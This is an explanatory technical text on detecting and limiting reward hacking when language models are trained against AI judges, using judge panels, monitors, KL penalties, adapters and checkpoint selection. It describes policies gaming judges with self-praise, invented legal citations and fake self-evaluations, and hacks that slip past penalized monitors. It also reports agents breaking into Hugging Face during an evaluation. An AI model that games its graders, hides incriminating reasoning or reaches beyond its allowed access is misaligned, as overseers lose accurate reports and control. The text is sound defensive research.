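The winner's curse applies to this evidence too. If a developer measures ten equally good checkpoints, each with a random error of about two points, the highest score will be about three points too high on average. Wahi therefore recommends a final set of questions that nobody has used to choose or stop anything. Wahi also suggests monitoring trained policies with impossible test cases, but cautions that a pass is a reason to investigate rather than proof of cheating, and that these cases should stay out of the ordinary quality score.

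### A signal from the policy's own probabilities

Running three expensive judges at every checkpoint costs a lot, so Mahmoud and colleagues also looked for a signal that needs no judge. Their self-internalization gap measures how much the policy's ordinary behaviour differs from its behaviour when it can read the rubric. At each checkpoint:

1. The policy writes ten answers to each of 300 prompts, with the rubric in its instructions.
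2. The same policy calculates how probable each of those answers is, once with the rubric in view and once without it.
3. A program takes the average log-probability per token in each case, subtracts the figure with the rubric from the figure without it, and averages over all the answers.

In symbols, with $\ell$ for the average log-probability per token of an answer $y$,

$$\Delta=\text{average of }\big[\ell_{\text{without rubric}}(y)-\ell_{\text{with rubric}}(y)\big]$$

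Suppose an answer about the deposit has an average log-probability per token of −0.5 with the rubric and −0.8 without it. The gap is −0.3, so each token is about 26% less likely, on a geometric average, when the policy can't see the rubric. If training later moves the second figure to −0.6, the gap shrinks to −0.1, and the policy now writes much as it would with the rubric. The gap can't be above zero on average, and its negative estimates the KL divergence between answering with and without the rubric, adjusted for length.

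In all four main runs, the gap followed the panel's score closely, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97. With the weak judge, the gap came closest to zero in the middle of training and then levelled off or widened, while with the strong judge it kept shrinking to the end. In every run, the gap's best checkpoint was within 100 steps of the panel's, but the training judge's score peaked at or next to the last checkpoint. The pattern held for policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters, and answer length didn't explain it.

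The correlations are weaker evidence than they seem, because any two curves that rise and then flatten will correlate strongly. The timing of the peaks is better evidence. A hundred steps is a wide margin in a run of about 475, but the decline was slow. In the medical run with the weak judge, the panel's score fell by only 0.02 in the 200 steps after its peak, so stopping somewhat late would have done little harm.

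A more serious limitation is that the gap misses whatever the rubric leaves out. In the medical run with the strong judge, the gap gave no reason to stop, yet the panel usually preferred the original model's answers when it judged without the rubric. The gap might also fail if the policy responds to a rubric by claiming to have met it, as the teacher model in one rubric experiment may have done. The gap would then shrink as the policy learned to make the same claims without seeing the rubric.

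### Finding the onset in training logs

A training run produces thousands of answers, and a trick that looks harmless in one answer can be obvious when it appears in half of them. Wang, Hao and colleagues built an agent, RHDA, to look for such patterns, and tested it on the six CHERRL runs in which a policy had learned to exploit an added bias.

RHDA is given the prompts, rubrics, answers and total scores, but not the bonus or the clean score. It compares early answers with late ones, proposes possible tricks, and writes code to count how often each appears. Then it narrows down the step at which a trick started to appear much more often and checks high-scoring answers from around that time. If the checks support none of the proposed tricks, it raises no alarm.

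The table compares its best version with Claude Code, a general coding agent, and with a simpler monitor that examines each step separately.

| Run | True onset (range) | RHDA | Claude Code with Opus | Step-by-step monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench, warm tone | 68 (68–79) | 75 | 90 | Missed |
| HealthBench, particular words | 91 (91–95) | 86 | 110 | Missed |
| HealthBench, self-praise | 460 (460–466) | 454 | 450 | Missed |
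| VerInstruct, particular words | 116 (115–161) | 132 | 151 | 169 |
| VerInstruct, three-part layout | 301 (301–443) | 383 | 121 | 283 |
| VerInstruct, self-praise | 478 (478–492) | 482 | 470 | 332 |

RHDA's errors add up to 120 steps, and 82 of those come from the layout run, where the true onset is uncertain. Showing the step-by-step monitor the scores didn't help. It still missed the same three runs, and its total error on the others rose from 217 to 300 steps.

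These are good results on a fairly easy version of the problem. Each run had one added bias, and all six runs in the comparison contained hacking, so the table can't show how often RHDA would raise a false alarm. An agent that compares early answers with late ones can't work until there are late answers, so it is better suited to choosing which saved checkpoint to return to than to stopping a run before the trick spreads.

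### KL penalties and early stopping

Wahi gives the policy that best balances the judge's score against a KL penalty:

$$q(y)\propto p_0(y)\,e^{\lambda \tilde r(y)}$$

Here $p_0$ is the starting policy, $\tilde r$ the judge's score, and a larger $\lambda$ means a weaker penalty.

Suppose 1% of a model's answers praise themselves, and the judge adds 0.5 to the score of any answer that does. If the answers are otherwise alike, self-praise spreads to 2.7% of them at $\lambda=2$, to 60% at $\lambda=10$ and to nearly all of them at $\lambda=20$. A strong penalty (a small $\lambda$) keeps self-praise rare, but it also holds back a real improvement that adds 0.5 to the score, such as giving the right deadline, by exactly the same factor.

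The formula also shows where a penalty helps. Two answers with the same score keep the relative odds they had in the starting model. A lone brace that scores no higher than a correct answer will therefore stay rare on questions the model usually gets right. On questions the model almost never gets right, few of its likely answers score as high as the brace, so the penalty must be much stronger to keep the brace rare. Actual training may stop well short of this ideal policy or reach a different one.

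The experimental results are mixed too. When Singhal and colleagues removed the penalty, answers got longer and won fewer comparisons. Gao and colleagues found that a penalty worked like stopping early, while Zhao and colleagues and Liu and colleagues both saw failures that penalties didn't prevent. A penalty seems worth using to restrain optimization, particularly to limit gibberish and repetition. Developers need other evidence to set its strength, because the right strength depends on how the judge's errors compare with real improvements.

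Early stopping is simpler but has the same problem. Someone has to know when to stop, and the proxy score doesn't show when, because quality can start to fall long before that score levels off. Best-of-*n* users face this choice when they pick a smaller *n* or a softer form of selection. Stopping early also can't make up for a poor judge. In Mahmoud and colleagues' work, the best HealthBench score of the weak judge's policy was below the final score of the strong judge's policy.

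Some exploits can be blocked more directly, however strong the optimization. An agent that can't open the file of expected answers can't copy them. Mechanical checks can also reject outputs in a broken format, and outcome measures can be placed where the agent can't reach them. Wahi cautions that such a check covers only what it tests, so an answer in the right format may still be wrong.

### Why a jury can share one mistake

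If one judge can be fooled, it is natural to ask several and average their scores. How much this helps depends on how far their errors coincide. Suppose each judge's error has a standard deviation of $\sigma$, and the errors of any two judges have a correlation of $\rho$. The average of $m$ judges then has an error with variance

$$\rho\,\sigma^2+\frac{(1-\rho)\,\sigma^2}{m}$$

Adding judges shrinks only the second term. With $\sigma$ at 10 points and $\rho$ at 0.5, five judges reduce the typical error from 10 points to 7.7, and an unlimited number would reduce it only to 7.1. These figures are for ordinary answers, before a search has selected for those that the whole jury overrates.

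Another option is to have several judges score each reply and use the lowest score. Suppose five judges give an honest reply scores between 64 and 66, with an average of 65. A reply with an invented statute gets 95 from one judge and 60, 60, 58 and 57 from the others. Averaging picks the reply with the invented statute, 66 to 65, while the lowest-score rule picks the honest one, 64 to 57. But if all five judges add two points for a confident summary, the lowest score also rises by two. The rule can also reject a good answer because one unusual judge scored it low.

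Researchers reached much the same view about reward models in 2023. Coste and colleagues found that combining an ensemble's scores cautiously, such as by taking the lowest, reduced overoptimization. Eisenstein and colleagues then found that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate" reward hacking, as their paper's title puts it. Some hacking survived because every member of the ensemble made similar errors.

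The 2026 experiments with language-model judges give little reason to revise that. When Elganayni and colleagues tuned a legal prompt to raise the lowest score from a panel of judges, the panel's score barely rose and DeepSeek-V3's own score fell. Mahmoud and colleagues found that their weak and strong judges made similar mistakes, and they take this as a sign that rubric grading itself has limits, beyond the blind spots of any one model. But two judges can make the same kind of mistake on different answers, and a panel would still help with those.

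Judges can also output an uncertainty estimate with each score, and training can give less weight to the uncertain scores. Wahi objects that estimates that are accurate for ordinary answers may not be accurate for the unusual ones that a search finds.

### Repairing the judge during training

A developer who finds an exploit can fix the judge by adding the exploit to its training data as a wrong answer, which worked well for Zhao and colleagues' truncated solutions, or by adding a criterion against it. Mahmoud and colleagues cite two papers on changing the criteria. In *AdvancedIF* (2025), policies wrote long evaluations of their own answers to fool the judge, and the developers added criteria against this. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) argues that a rubric written before training will miss behaviour that appears only as the policy changes, so it updates the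 rubric during training.

Each repair changes which exploit raises the score most. When Lyu and colleagues blocked the pattern a policy had exploited, the policy soon exploited another. An audit of exposure before training can suggest which pattern the policy will exploit next, but only among patterns that somebody has thought to measure.

Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) warn in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* that penalizing the hacks a monitor detects can teach a policy to hack in ways the monitor misses. A monitor that works well at the start of training may therefore miss nearly all hacks by the end, and the falling number of detected hacks will look like success.

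Their alternative, GRAFT, leaves out the penalty. When a monitor flags an answer as a hack, the training update may change only an adapter, a set of parameters that the developer removes after training. The policy can still learn the hack, but what it learns is removed with the adapter. In their tests, removing the adapter also prevented hacks that the monitors couldn't detect. One likely reason is that once the adapter produces a hack, learning it in the rest of the model adds less reward. They tested only small models and simple monitors, so it is too early to say whether GRAFT would work against a subtle hack in a large model.

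Repairing the judge also makes scores from before and after the repair hard to compare. If the average drops, the policy may have got worse or the judge may have become stricter. One can find out by having the repaired judge rescore answers from earlier checkpoints. If those scores also drop sharply, some of the earlier progress was not real.

### What laboratories say they do

OpenAI changed its training rules in 2026, after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an evaluation. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement-learning run continues. OpenAI aspires to make this documentation a safety case, a full argument from evidence like those used in aviation and nuclear power.

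The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* summarizes the practical advice. Developers should clean their training data with agents and by hand so that training doesn't reward hacks. They should tune automated graders to penalize attempts to exploit the test environment. They should not show the graders the policy's chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning it writes before answering.

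Hiding a policy's reasoning from the judge keeps that reasoning useful to a separate monitor that reads it for signs of cheating, as long as the monitor's verdicts don't affect the reward. If the judge rewards honest-looking reasoning, a policy can earn that reward by cheating as before and leaving out the incriminating thoughts, and the monitor would then find nothing. Hiding the reasoning also removes one way to impress the judge with text that no user will see. Such text accounted for most of the apparent gains in the experiment with agents that never stop thinking. However, a judge that can't see the reasoning can't tell a lucky guess from a sound solution.

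The rule is easy to break by accident. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* reports that graders saw the chain of thought in some of the training of recent OpenAI models. Redwood, an AI safety organization, examined OpenAI's evidence that this had not made the models harder to monitor, and its reviewer mostly agreed with the analysis. The reviewer had discussed the matter with OpenAI staff, but an outside review is still stronger evidence than OpenAI's account alone.

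In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) added that the company now requires stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training and tests how well monitors can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. It relies heavily on isolating models during training because it can't yet count on their alignment. Most of this concerns agents that attack their surroundings rather than judges that overrate confident summaries, but the advice on graders applies to both problems. We can't tell from a company's statement of good practice how much hacking this advice prevents.

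### Choosing between four checkpoints

Suppose a developer trains the tenant assistant against a judge and saves four checkpoints. The training judge and a reference judge from another model family both score the checkpoints' answers from 0 to 100. Housing advisers also compare 200 answers from each checkpoint with the original model's answers. The advisers can consult the law, but they don't know which model wrote which answer.

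| Step | Training judge | Reference judge | Advisers prefer the checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 62 | 58 | 56% |
| 200 | 71 | 64 | 63% |
| 300 | 80 | 67 | 58% |
| 400 | 88 | 66 | 47% |

The training judge favours step 400, the reference judge step 300 and the advisers step 200.

Step 400 is easy to rule out. The training judge's score rose by eight points after step 300, but the reference score fell by one, and the advisers no longer preferred the checkpoint to the original model. Their preference rate fell from 58% to 47%, a little over twice the standard error of the difference, so the drop probably isn't chance.

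Steps 200 and 300 are harder to separate. The advisers' figures differ by five points, which is about one standard error. The reference judge scores step 300 higher, but the trend in its scores already gives some reason for suspicion. Its score rose by six points between steps 100 and 200 but by only three between steps 200 and 300, while the training judge's score rose by nine each time.

The developer can settle this with two inexpensive checks. First, the advisers can directly compare answers from steps 200 and 300 on new questions. Suppose they prefer step 200 in 56% of 400 pairs, which is 2.4 standard errors from an even split. Second, the developer can read the answers on which the advisers and the reference judge disagreed. Suppose many of the step-300 answers cite nonexistent sections of the housing act. Neither judge can look up the act, but a program can check every citation against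 it, and it finds invented sections in 2% of answers at step 200 and 19% at step 300.

The developer should keep step 200. It would have been the sensible choice even without the extra checks, because the advisers saw no clear benefit from step 300 and another hundred steps of training against the judge give the policy more time to learn tricks that nobody has noticed. The 63% is probably a little too high because the developer picked the best of four figures, so the developer should report a figure from a fresh set of questions. If the developer adds the citation check to the reward and trains further, the new run should start from step 200, before the invented sections became common.
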